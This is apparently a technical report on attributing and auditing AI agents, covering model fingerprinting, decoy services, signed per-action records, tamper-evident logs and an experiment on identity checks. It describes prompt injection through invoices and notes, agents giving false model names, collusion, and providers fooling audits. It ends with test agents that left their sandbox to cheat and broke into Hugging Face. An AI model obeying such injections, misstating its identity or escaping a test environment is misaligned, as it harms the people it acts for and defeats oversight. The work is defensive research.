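The test works well when the model comes from a different family, but it is unreliable for the previous release, which is a likely substitute. The last two rows show the same model under different provider settings, so the settings alone can determine whether the test detects it. On short answers, the test raised an alarm in at most 1.3% of audits of services that used a heavily quantized version.

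An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of computing, so Alice's company could repeat it every week. But it can show only that a batch contains too many unusual answers, so it can't identify the model that approved a particular €4,000 payment.

Some providers also report the probability of each token, which makes the comparison much more sensitive. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method and say it can reveal even quantization. But many providers don't release the probabilities, and differences in hardware and software also change them slightly.

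### False alarms when substitution is rare

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 services, and 1% of them substitute models. The test detects 95% of the substitutions and gives a false alarm for 5% of honest services.

| | Services | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute models | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct, so a company that accused its provider after every alarm would be wrong about five times out of six.

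Some honest services are unusual in ways that don't change, so repeating the test would probably flag them again. One service openly added its own system prompt to every request, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Repeating the test would help if false alarms were random. In that case, a second test of the 590 services would leave about 90 correct alarms and 25 false ones.

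Starting with a lower false-alarm rate helps more. At 0.5% and the same sensitivity, about two-thirds of the alarms would be correct. On 22 of the 26 honest services, *API-TAIL* stayed below that rate for both short and long answers.

Substitution seems to be far more common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three popular resellers that claimed to provide models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven of the services, or about 46%, failed a fingerprint check. If 46% of services substituted models, about 94% of alarms from the test with a 5% false-alarm rate would be correct. The three resellers may not be typical, and the fingerprint check can itself be wrong. Still, an alarm is much more likely to be correct for an unknown reseller than for a provider with a good record.

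### Say Shibboleth: identifying a model from its requests

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) studied what a receiving service can learn when it can't question the model. They built decoy services and had agents attack them. The decoys offered things an attacker would want, such as access keys, but only after the agent did something that might reveal its model.

The main experiment covered 15 models. The researchers ran most of them in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools and carry out its actions. Claude Opus 5 also ran in a fourth, Claude Code. Each agent got one of seven tasks, such as collecting passwords or getting in without being noticed.

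One decoy was an MCP server that required each client to name its model when it connected. The client then had to write several short pieces, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before the server released the keys.

Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, often that of a retired model. Of the 15 models, 13 claimed at least once to be the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore made a list of common false names and used the first plausible name that wasn't on it. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for the first name given.

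They also compared the agents' writing with samples from each model by counting sequences of two to five characters. The combined method used the declared name if it was plausible and the writing comparison otherwise.

| Decoy | Declared name | Writing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change-request desk for agents | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Remote login server | 84% | not tested | not tested |

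Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing contains useful evidence. The combined results hardly changed on a task or harness left out of the samples. Across the decoys, accuracy ranged from 79% for Hy3 to 100% for Grok-4.6.

A separate test compared the required field with prompt injection. Five models each attacked the MCP server three times, and the field revealed the true model name in 14 of 15 runs. The researchers then removed the field and planted instructions asking the agent to report its model. The instructions revealed the true name in none of 30 runs, and the agents recognized them as an attack. Much of the difference is probably because connection forms can ordinarily ask for a model name.

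The required field works only if the agent's operator doesn't mind the model being identified. When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs. The accuracy of identifying models by their declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying them by their writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

The researchers suggest trusting a declared name only if they have writing samples from the named model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raised the combined accuracy from 8% to 79%. But all three false names in the experiment belonged to models they had no samples from. An attacker who claimed to be one of the 15 known models would get past this defence unless the service also checked that the writing matched the name.

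### Traces of the agent's software

The harness also leaves traces. Pasquini and colleagues built another decoy with a log that exposed three access credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of a credential before the model sees it. Hermes Agent shortens two of the three, OpenClaw hides part of a different pair, and OpenCode and Claude Code leave all three intact. The credential an agent tries to log in with shows what its harness passed to the model.

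The decoy also delayed one response for 150 seconds to measure the harness's timeout, and recorded whether the agent's requests arrived together or one at a time. These signs identified the right harness in 92% of runs. But Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of the signs attributed to it may have come from the model.

A payment service could borrow from these methods by requiring a model name and a written reason for each payment. This might work less well than the decoys because a business agent may fill in the same template every time. A platform can also have ordinary code write the payment reason instead of the model, whereas an attacker has to write to a decoy's form to get the keys.

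### What fingerprints can tell apart

| Difference | What the tests can show |
|---|---|
| Model family | often clear from token counts or writing |
| Version | sometimes clear, but close releases are easy to confuse |
| Fine-tune (a model with extra training) | usually the same token counts; no error rates in these experiments |
| Quantization | no change in token counts, and little in writing; token probabilities may show it |
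| User or instance | nothing |

The last row matters most for attribution. Agents that use the same model in the same harness may have the same fingerprint, so an investigator still needs a credential or the platform's records to find Alice's session.

### Using a fingerprint with a signed claim

A signed model claim can name an exact version and connect it to one instance and user, but the claim may be false or out of date. Although a fingerprint is much less precise, it can expose a false claim that passes every signature check, because the platform doesn't write the fingerprint.

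If the invoice payer's token names `example-model-2.1` but several hundred of its saved messages look like they came from another model family, the investigator has good reason to ask the platform for its model logs. The signed claim also makes the test easier, since the investigator has to check only one named model instead of searching through hundreds. Even if the messages match the named model, the platform could have used a closely related release or a quantized version.

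A dishonest provider can also fake fingerprints. Besides changing token counts and declared names, it can recognize questions that look like an audit and send them to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues warn that this can defeat even comparisons of token probabilities. A platform could sign a claim for version 2.1, use version 2.1 to answer auditors, and give Alice a cheaper model the rest of the time. It would pass the audit, and its signed tokens would still verify. Messages saved from Alice's ordinary work would be a better test, because the platform produced them before it knew that anyone would check. Hardware evidence from the provider's servers could show more directly which model ran, if the provider agreed to supply it.

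## Agent Authenticator: a signed record of each action

Suppose the invoice payer makes 50 payments during its token's 300-second lifetime, and one of them sends €4,000 to a fraudster. The payment service's log contains the same token 50 times. Each request may also have its own DPoP proof, but the proof doesn't include the amount or the payee. The agent's side has therefore signed nothing that connects it to the €4,000 payment.

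Some designs use one token for many requests, so the token can't show which request caused harm. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lets one agent reuse a token for requests to another until the token expires or reaches a set number of requests. These limits restrict how much a stolen token can be used.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a stricter standard, called agent nonrepudiation. For every action that someone may have to account for, a record must link the agent's identity, the action's inputs and outputs, and the action's position in the session. Nobody, including the agent's operator, should be able to deny or change any of these afterwards without a verifier noticing.

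Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would meet part of this standard by signing each action separately. The design has not been built yet, so its speed and usability are unknown.

### Keys, roles and the mandate

The design adapts passkeys, which replace a person's passwords with a separate key pair for each website. Under W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, a credential can be used only by the site it was made for. The browser identifies the requesting site, so a user who mistakes a fake bank page for the real one can't give the fake page a useful signature. An agent can't use passkeys by itself, because each use requires a person's gesture.

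| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Agent | runs the model and any programs it starts; holds no keys |
| Runtime | starts the agent, makes its network connections and states which site it has reached |
| Authenticator | runs as a separate process, keeps a different key for each service in protected hardware, and signs |
| Alice | sets the limits and approves high-risk actions with her own passkey |
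| Payment service | checks the signatures and limits |

Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice sends the agent to a copy of the payment site. The runtime takes the site's name from the encrypted connection rather than from the model. The authenticator has no key for the copy, so it can't sign a login there.

Alice sets the agent's limits in a mandate. The authenticator shows her a draft in plain language, and she signs its hash with her passkey. Her mandate for the invoice payer might be:

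```
agent key        digest of the invoice payer's public key
service          payments.example
allowed          pay supplier invoices up to €5,000 each
ask Alice first  any payment above €1,000
sub-agents       not allowed
expires          31 October 2026
```

The mandate also names the authenticator and the lowest level of key protection Alice will accept. Ganesan defines four levels, from keys stored in ordinary software to keys in a protected environment that also isolates and measures the agent's program.

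### The signed data for one payment

When the agent wants to pay €4,000, the payment service sends a random challenge. The authenticator confirms that the mandate allows the payment, then signs a set of fields that Ganesan calls AgentData:

```
service and origin   payments.example
challenge            the payment service's random value
credential           the invoice payer's key at this service
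mandate              digest of the mandate Alice signed
key protection       level 2, dedicated secure hardware
counter              42
action               pay €4,000 to Harbour Print
mb                   yes
ha                   yes
```

The counter must rise with every signature. If a thief copied the key and signed with 43, the real authenticator's next signature would also carry 43. The payment service would reject it and revoke the key. The thief's payment might already have gone through, but the repeated number would show that two copies of the key existed. The counter doesn't have to rise by exactly one, so a jump from 42 to 45 doesn't prove that requests are missing.

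The `mb` flag means the agent is acting within its mandate, and the `ha` flag means a person approved this particular action. A €400 payment would have only `mb`. For a €4,000 payment, the authenticator sends a summary to Alice's phone, and she approves it with her passkey. Her signature covers the hash of these exact fields, including the challenge and the counter, so nobody can reuse it for another payment. The payment service checks her signature as well as the `ha` flag.

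An ordinary passkey signs a hash without interpreting it, so Alice has to trust the software that shows her the summary. If that software displayed €400 while the hash covered €4,000, her signature on the larger payment would still be valid.

The design also doesn't specify how much detail the action field must contain. If the field contained only "create a payment", the signature would cover no more of the payment than a DPoP proof does. Even with full detail, the payment service has to compare the signed action with the agent's later request, because the service checks AgentData first and then issues a short-lived token for the agent to use. Otherwise, the agent could get a signature for a €400 payment and then request one for €4,000. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists such mismatches between approved and executed actions among the threats to an agent's audit trail.

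AgentData identifies Alice through her mandate and the agent through its key. It doesn't always identify the running instance, because the same key on Alice's laptop can serve many sessions until the mandate expires. In the cloud, each key lasts for one task. AgentData's fields don't name the model or include a build hash.

### Why the agent must not sign its own record

The authenticator writes a record entry each time it signs or refuses an action. The entry names the agent, the mandate, the action, its target and the outcome. The authenticator signs the entry with an evidence key, which is separate from the keys it uses for services.

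If an agent writes its own record, an injected instruction could make it misreport a payment as easily as it could make it send one. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) criticizes current monitoring products for this weakness, because they collect their traces from inside the agent or from its operator's systems. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) partly addresses the problem by having the runtime carry out each tool call and create a receipt with a secret key that the model can't reach, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. The operator could still forge one, because the receipt uses a message authentication code and the operator has the secret key.

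*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an IETF draft, recommends a recorder independent of the agent for all but its two lowest levels of trust. Sharif argues that such a recorder has no incentive to leave anything out, but if the recorder is a gateway run by the same company as the agent, the company may want to hide a mistake. Ganesan's authenticator has the same problem, because it typically runs on the machine of the person or company whose agent is under suspicion.

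Figuera proposes that the receiving service sign instead. The payment service would sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds. An agent's operator couldn't forge a receipt without the service's key, but a dishonest service could sign a false one for the operator. Figuera concedes that no services had adopted the scheme and that they have little reason to.

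The two kinds of record would work well together. Ganesan's entry shows what the authenticator allowed before the payment, so it can be marked "allowed" even if the bank then rejected the payment. Figuera's receipt shows what the service reports receiving and doing. For high-risk systems, Sharif's draft similarly requires separate entries before and after any action that moves money.

### Altering one entry in a chain

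Each entry in Ganesan's record contains a digest of the one before, which makes the record a hash chain. Here is a chain of three entries, with made-up digests shortened to four digits:

| Entry | Action and outcome | Digest of previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:15:00, pay €400 to Northgate Paper, allowed | none | `3fa2` |
| 2 | 14:15:20, pay €4,000 to Harbour Print, approved by Alice | `3fa2` | `b81c` |
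| 3 | 14:16:05, pay €250 to Northgate Paper, allowed | `b81c` | `60d7` |

If somebody at the company changes €4,000 to €400 in entry 2, the entry's digest becomes `19e5`. Entry 3 still contains the old digest, `b81c`, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch. The forger can put `19e5` into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's own digest to `e4f0`.

Both altered entries also need new signatures. The authenticator periodically replaces its evidence key so that someone who gets the current key can't sign for earlier periods. If the entries belong to the current period and the forger can use the key, the forged chain will pass every check.

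The payment service can still expose the forgery because every signed request includes the chain's latest digest. When the agent makes another payment at 14:20, the service receives `60d7`, which matches no entry in the forged chain. By keeping that digest, the service can also expose a deletion. If the forger removed entry 3, the first two entries would still form a valid chain, and only someone who had kept `60d7` could show that there was a third.

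*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a similar record by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last event, which has no successor. It also missed every fork, a second version of the log that is consistent from start to finish. Comparing the forks with digests published earlier on a blockchain exposed all of them.

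The recorder added about 48 microseconds to a typical event. Publishing a digest after every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events at the assumed fees. If the agent performed one action a second, an intruder could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of unpublished history.

### Transparency logs and independent custodians

Ganesan would also periodically register the chain's latest digest with a transparency service. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an IETF standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a service that keeps an append-only list of signed statements and returns a signed receipt for each. Auditors can read the whole list, so the service can't show one history to Alice's company and another to the bank without risking detection. A dishonest company can still register a false statement, but it can't secretly withdraw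 it later.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual draft that expires on 15 October 2026, applies this standard to agents. An independent custodian checks every entry before accepting it. The entries have consecutive numbers, so a missing one leaves a gap. The custodian also refuses any entry whose stated capture time is more than 300 seconds old. A company that added a forgotten approval a week later would have to give it a current capture time, which would show the delay. Emirdag warns that these guarantees fail if the agent's operator also runs the log, or if the operator and the custodian collude.

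An investigator also needs to know that a log has returned all the receipts. Figuera points out that a log could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass their checks. Downloading the whole log avoids this but takes more work. Publishing receipts in several independent logs also helps, because if one log omits a receipt, the investigator can still get it from the others.

### Actions outside the record and harmful actions within it

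Ganesan's authenticator records only actions that need one of its keys. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent change a supplier's account number in a spreadsheet on Alice's laptop, and the agent pays that supplier an hour later. The record contains the payment, but it contains the change only if the runtime reports it. Ganesan would label that entry as runtime-reported because it comes from the agent's own software. An agent that finds an old API key in a configuration file could also use it without the authenticator, leaving no entry.

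An administrator can stop the authenticator, but this leaves a gap in its signed heartbeats, the regular messages that show it is running. If the heartbeats stop at 14:10 and resume at 14:25, an investigator knows that the record for those 15 minutes may be incomplete, but not what happened in them. A crash could leave the same gap. The agent couldn't use the authenticator's keys during that time, so it could act at an outside service only with another credential or a token it already had.

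An administrator might do more harm by leaving the authenticator on. On a laptop, the authenticator signs only for programs it recognizes as part of the agent, but Ganesan concedes that an administrator can defeat this check. A different program could then make a payment under the invoice payer's name, and the record would have a genuine signature for it and no gap.

An injected instruction that stays within the mandate also produces a normal entry. A fraudulent invoice for €900 is below the €1,000 threshold, so the authenticator signs the payment with `mb` set and `ha` not set. A fraudster who wanted €4,000 could avoid Alice's approval by sending five invoices for €800 each, unless her mandate also limited the total. The record would at least help an investigator find all five payments.

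Lowering the threshold would send Alice more requests, and she might start approving them by reflex, as South and colleagues predict. If she approved 60 payments in a day, her signatures wouldn't show whether she had read each summary. Ganesan limits approvals to the actions listed in the mandate and says that user studies are needed. Bindschaedler and colleagues' record includes the approval prompt and the time of approval, so an investigator could at least see what the software showed Alice.

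### What to keep after the tokens expire

Services stop accepting a token once it expires, but its signature is still valid as evidence. An investigator in March can check a token from the previous September if someone kept the material needed to interpret it.

| Keep | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Old public keys, with the dates they were in use or revoked | to check old signatures and identify the signers |
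| Signed mandates | AgentData contains only a mandate's digest |
| Prompts, tool definitions and settings | a configuration hash can confirm a saved copy but can't recreate it |
| Program builds and their source code | a build hash is useful only with the program it identifies |
| Tables that link keys and instance identifiers to users and sessions | `inst-7f3a` means nothing without them |
| Invoices, messages and tool results | an injected instruction would be here |

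A thief who steals a service's signing key can write any date into a false receipt, so a receipt's own date can't prove that it was signed before the key was revoked. Figuera instead compares the date of revocation with the time at which the public log accepted the receipt, which the thief can't backdate. Genuine receipts logged before the revocation stay valid, but false receipts that the thief logged between the theft and the revocation also pass this check.

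The records often contain only hashes of inputs and outputs. To protect privacy, Sharif's draft forbids storing the raw data in them, so the company has to keep the originals in a separate system. If the company loses the originals, the hashes can show that the record existed but can't recover its contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues store encrypted originals and give each event its own key, so an auditor can read three events out of a thousand without seeing the rest. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for the messages in a session, which would make saved originals easier to compare across platforms.

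Sharif recommends keeping records for at least 12 months after a session ends if the EU's AI Act classes the system as high-risk, and six months otherwise. Under the shorter period, the records of a fraud could already be deleted when a yearly audit uncovers it 11 months later.

Privacy law may require a company to delete part of a record sooner. Sharif would replace the deleted entry with a tombstone containing the entry's identifier, time and original hash, and the reason for deletion. A checker can then follow the chain past the deleted contents. But a company could also delete an embarrassing entry and give privacy as the reason. The tombstone would show that an entry for a tool call had existed at 14:15:20, but the investigator would have to ask the payment service what the call was.

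## Agent Trust Infrastructure: an experiment on what identity checks stop

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, added their checks one at a time and repeated the attacks after each addition, so their November 2026 results show fairly clearly which attacks an identity check can stop. The checks had no measurable effect on one of the attacks, a prompt injection. When Goswami tested Agentic JWT, he switched on separate identities, permissions, keys and configuration hashes all at once, so his results can't show which of them blocked an attack.

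### Eight simulated organizations

The experiment simulates a federation of eight university-like organizations. Each runs the same five agents, one for admissions, one for financial aid, one for the registrar, one for advising, and a liaison that handles all contact with other organizations. Every agent has its own database and must ask another office's agent for anything stored elsewhere. The organizations use six frameworks (toolkits for building agents), but the attacks ran in only two of them, and most stayed inside one.

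Requests pass through a monitor, a program outside the language model that can refuse them. It has five layers.

| Layer | What it reads | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | the request's signature and the sender's identifier | requests without a valid signature |
| Certificate trust | the certificate that the sender's organization signed | expired certificates, unknown issuers, issuers that vouch for another organization's agents, and revoked partners |
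| Attestation | the model, tools and system prompt of the agent about to run | anything that differs from the approved version |
| Policy | each database read or write | writes to another organization's records, repeated transactions, and bulk reads from financial aid |
| Log | each database read or write | nothing |

The organizations exchange public keys directly, with no central authority, so a thief who steals one organization's signing key can't create agents in another's name.

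Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attacks, each in five wordings. They ran each wording three times on each of five models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), for 75 trials per attack. They began with no defence, then added the four blocking layers one at a time in the order above, repeating the trials after each addition. Five judge models assessed each trial against a written rubric and decided by majority vote whether the system had stopped the attack. Nguyen and Husain also ran six ordinary tasks to test whether the checks interfered with normal work.

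### Results by layer

| Case | No defence | All blocking layers | Layer responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no account | 20% stopped | 100% stopped | identity |
| Swapped model | 0% stopped | 100% stopped | attestation |
| Altered system prompt | 27% stopped | 100% stopped | attestation |
| Prompt injection | 51% stopped | 52% stopped | none |
| Collusion | 31% stopped | 32% stopped | none |
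| Average of all 14 attacks | 43% stopped | 84% stopped | |
| Ordinary tasks | 91% completed | 92% completed | |

Many attacks failed even with no defence, because the models refused to take part.

The outsider asks the liaison for a student's grade average. The identity layer rejects the unsigned request before the model sees it, so the wording makes no difference. However, an outsider could get past this layer by generating a key pair and signing the request, because an agent's identifier is a digest of its own public key. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a valid key doesn't show which organization an agent belongs to, and they leave that to the certificate layer.

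The certificate layer stopped every impersonation attempt in a case called "stolen certificate", compared with 56% when only the identity layer was on. The name is misleading, because the impersonator presents a certificate that the monitor can't verify. A thief with a genuine certificate and its private key would pass until somebody revoked them. The layer also stopped every expired certificate, but the prototype stores the expiry date outside the part of the certificate that the issuer signs. An attacker who can edit a certificate could therefore postpone its expiry, which the trials didn't test.

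In the swapped-model case, the registrar's agent ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of its approved model. The substitute did the registrar's work normally, so there was nothing for a model to refuse, and without attestation the system stopped none of the 75 trials. Attestation compares the model in use with the approved one, so it doesn't depend on how the substitute behaves.

The policy layer was only partly successful. In one attack, an organization tells another to change its records to show that a student has graduated. The monitor refuses any write outside the organization where the request began, which raised the share of these attacks stopped from 16% to 71%. The judges may have counted some attacks as successes when the agent only claimed to have updated the record, leaving the monitor no write to refuse. The rule against repeated transactions raised the share of replayed approvals stopped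 from 15% to 75%. It missed some because it looks for a transaction number, which some models left out.

The limit on bulk reads from financial aid had no measurable benefit, since most models already refused to export every student's award. The share of bulk-export attacks stopped fell from 96% with no defence to 81% with all the blocking layers. Nguyen and Husain treat unexplained swings of 10 to 25 percentage points as noise. The changes for prompt injection and collusion are much smaller, at one trial out of 75 each.

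### Four places for a hidden instruction

Although its result for prompt injection was low, the monitor completely stopped three other attacks that also brought a hidden instruction to the agent.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | All blocking layers | What the monitor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% | the approved prompt |
| The output of a replaced search tool | 79% | 100% | the approved tools |
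| Onboarding material from a compromised partner | 37% | 100% | the list of revoked partners |
| Advising notes | 51% | 52% | nothing |

The monitor didn't recognize the instruction in any of these cases. It caught the altered prompt because an organization approves a system prompt's hash in advance, and any added sentence changes that hash. Advising notes can't be checked this way because people keep adding to them, and nobody can approve the hash of a note before it is written. The monitor could require each author to sign their notes, but a signature would identify the author without showing whether the note was safe for an agent to read.

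The other two successes are also more limited than they appear. The monitor blocked the compromised partner because the receiving organization had already revoked it. Before then, the same material would have passed the certificate check. If the approved search tool had found a web page with a hidden instruction, the attestation layer would not have flagged it, because the tool itself hadn't changed.

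When the advising agent obeys the note, every check passes, just as every check would pass if an agent obeyed the hidden instruction in Alice's invoice. The credential correctly names an approved agent, but that agent is following an outsider's instructions. Otsuka and colleagues call this kind of hijacking "puppeteering".

Actions can be harder to trace when several agents are involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case close to that of Alice's invoice payer. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The coordinator passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only restriction, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the finance agent, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

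Even so, the model's name in a credential could be a useful clue. In Nguyen and Husain's injection case, two of the five models never resisted the hidden instruction, while another resisted in 93% of trials. If the logged model was one of the two that never resisted, an investigator would have good reason to check early on what the agent had read.

### How far the percentages carry

The overall rise from 43% to 84% is an unweighted average over 14 attacks, most of which the researchers designed a layer to stop, so it isn't the share of real attacks that an organization would block. If half the attacks on an organization were prompt injections and the rest were spread evenly over the other 13 types, the same results would give a rise from about 47% to 69%. For the three attacks that no blocking layer addresses (prompt injection, collusion and an office agent told to ignore its role), the average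 rises only from 42% to 50%, which is within the noise.

The researchers also inferred nine of the 70 results behind the averages instead of running the tests. For expired certificates, issuers that vouch for the wrong organization, and altered system prompts, they ran only the baseline and the step that stops the attack, then inferred the other three steps. The reasoning is sound, since a request that the certificate layer has refused never reaches the later layers. For the 11 attacks that they ran at every step, the average rises from 40% to 80%.

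Failed model calls are a bigger concern. In the baseline and identity runs of those 11 attacks, three of the five models sometimes returned an empty reply or hit a usage limit, and the researchers didn't remove these trials. Empty replies contain no student data, so the judges may have counted some of them as stopped attacks. That would make the baseline look safer than it was and the improvement look smaller.

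The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, but four of the five were also models under test, so they sometimes graded their own transcripts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can overrate their own output even when they follow a written rubric. On one set of medical questions, a small model raised its own score by almost 11 points. The bias was smaller for criteria that a judge could verify, such as whether an answer followed an instruction. Whether an agent revealed a grade is also fairly easy to verify. Any bias should affect the trials before and after a layer was added similarly, so the changes are more trustworthy than the absolute levels.

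The models are old and small. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3 Haiku as retired on 20 April 2026, seven months before the paper appeared. Newer models resist injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

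Later models differ widely too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes test results in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%, which means an agent would obey about two of every 1,000 malicious invoices it read.

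These tests used different attacks, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the 49% of injections that succeeded in Nguyen and Husain's baseline. In a repeat of the experiment with current models, far fewer injections would probably succeed in the baseline. The identity and attestation layers would still add almost nothing, because neither reads the notes.

### Attestation without protected hardware

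The 100% results for the swapped model and the altered prompt depend on accurate reports of the model and prompt in use. In the experiment, the monitor ran in the same process as the agents and used unsigned values from the surrounding program. Excluding the prompt hash, the attestation check took 0.2 microseconds, long enough to compare two stored values but much too short to verify a signature. The identity and certificate checks, which do verify signatures, took 151 microseconds.

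Nguyen and Husain have also released ATI as a software package, but they did not use it in the trials. The package puts the attestation report in an Entity Attestation Token, the signed format that Lundblade and colleagues define, and identifies agents with the WIMSE group's credential format. The IETF posted a new draft of that credential format on 30 October.

The agent's own host computer supplies the values in the signed report, so an intruder who controls the host can falsify them, as with Agentic JWT's hashes. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and suggest hardware attestation as a remedy, but haven't built it. The trials therefore measured how well the monitor detects a changed configuration on an uncompromised host.

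The simulation also simplified contact between organizations. In the design, the receiving organization checks the sender's signature and certificate and attests its own agent before answering. In the simulation, the monitor made these checks only where a request first entered the federation. When one liaison contacted another, the monitor checked only whether the partner had been revoked, then applied the policy rules. The trials did not test whether signatures and certificates work between computers run by different organizations.

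Nguyen and Husain expect their results to hold on all six frameworks because the monitor runs outside the framework's code. That is plausible, but the evidence is that one ordinary task succeeded once on each framework with GPT-4o-mini. They also argue that the checks are fast enough for normal use. They measured about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, which is negligible compared with a one-second model call, but they didn't test thousands of agents at once.

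The results on ordinary tasks give some evidence that the checks don't interfere with ordinary work. The agents completed 82 of 90 trials without ATI and 83 with it. The tasks probably didn't include a legitimate change to another organization's records, though, since the policy layer would have refused it. An organization that needs such changes would have to write more precise rules.

### Limiting an agent that obeys an outsider

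The hidden instruction in the advising notes told the agent to include a particular string in its reply. The policy layer checks only database calls, so the injection result doesn't show that limits on tool calls are useless against prompt injection. If the instruction had been to change a record at another organization, the existing rule would have refused the write, though it would have allowed a change to records at the agent's own organization.

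Tighter limits could prevent more of the damage. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) argue that a system is secure only if an agent can't exceed its authority even when an attacker controls everything its model writes. They built a program that runs outside the model, gives each agent a token for its current task, and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a hijacked agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token.

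Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their figure of 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that the simulation assigned, so it shows that the program enforced the limits, but not how narrowly a company could set them in practice. The hijacked agent could still misuse the actions it is allowed, for example by paying a fraudulent invoice.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he expects this risk to remain because a language model can't keep commands separate from data as a database can. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted program that others can trick into using its authority for them. He recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is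 unacceptable.

One rule he discusses reduces an agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While the invoice payer reads a supplier's invoice, it would have only the supplier's permissions and couldn't make a payment. A separate step would have to authorize the payment without giving the model the supplier's free text, for example by checking the account number against a list Alice had approved. This would stop the hidden instruction about a new account, but the software would have to track who wrote each piece of text, which none of ATI's layers does.

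### The log and the two-office flag

ATI's log could help after an attack that the blocking layers missed. It is a hash chain in which each entry records the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a digest of the tool's arguments. The organization signs each entry with the same key it uses to certify its agents. Anyone who steals that key can create agents in the organization's name and write false log entries for them.

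In a short test, the researchers changed the agent, model, time, tool and arguments in existing entries, and the verification program found every change. It didn't detect entries missing from the end, which is a limitation of hash chains with no outside copy of the latest digest.

If the advising agent read the poisoned notes from its database, the log might contain this entry:

```
agent      digest of the advising agent's public key
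model      gpt-4o-mini
time       14:15:00
tool       db_read
arguments  digest of the query
previous   digest of the previous entry
```

This would look like any other read. The digest covers the agent's query but not the notes that came back, and the log records neither the prompt nor the agent's reply. An investigator would know the agent had looked something up at 14:15, but would need a separate copy of the notes to find the instruction. The log couldn't show whether that copy was complete, whereas BAID's proofs include a digest of what the tools returned.

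The user may not notice an attack. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. David C recommends that companies consider logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He also suggests watching for failed calls, because attackers usually need several attempts. It is unclear whether ATI's log would include failed calls, because the paper says in one place that the log records every checked action and in another that it records allowed actions.

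The log flags one suspicious pattern, a single request that reads private data from two or more offices, so that a person can review it later. In the collusion case, such a request combines a student's financial-aid data from one office with grades from another to build a profile. The monitor lets the request through because an adviser may need both records to help the student, so blocking it would also block legitimate work.

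The results for collusion barely improved because the flag detects the pattern only after the agent has read the data, and the researchers counted only attacks that the system stopped. They report that the log flags the collusion case but give no detection rate. One of the six ordinary tasks also reads from two offices and gets the same flag, so the reviewer has to find out why somebody wanted the data. Someone who knew the rule could avoid the flag by requesting the financial-aid data and the grades separately.

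## The 2026 agent intrusions: who could be identified, and how

The researchers in Nguyen and Husain's simulation always knew which agent had sent a request, but the organizations that real agents broke into in 2026 did not. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found that the intruders were its own agents. An Australian government agency learned of another break-in only when OpenAI wrote to it 84 days later.

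### What Hugging Face could see

OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the agents left the test environment and looked for ways to cheat. They got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers (the processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

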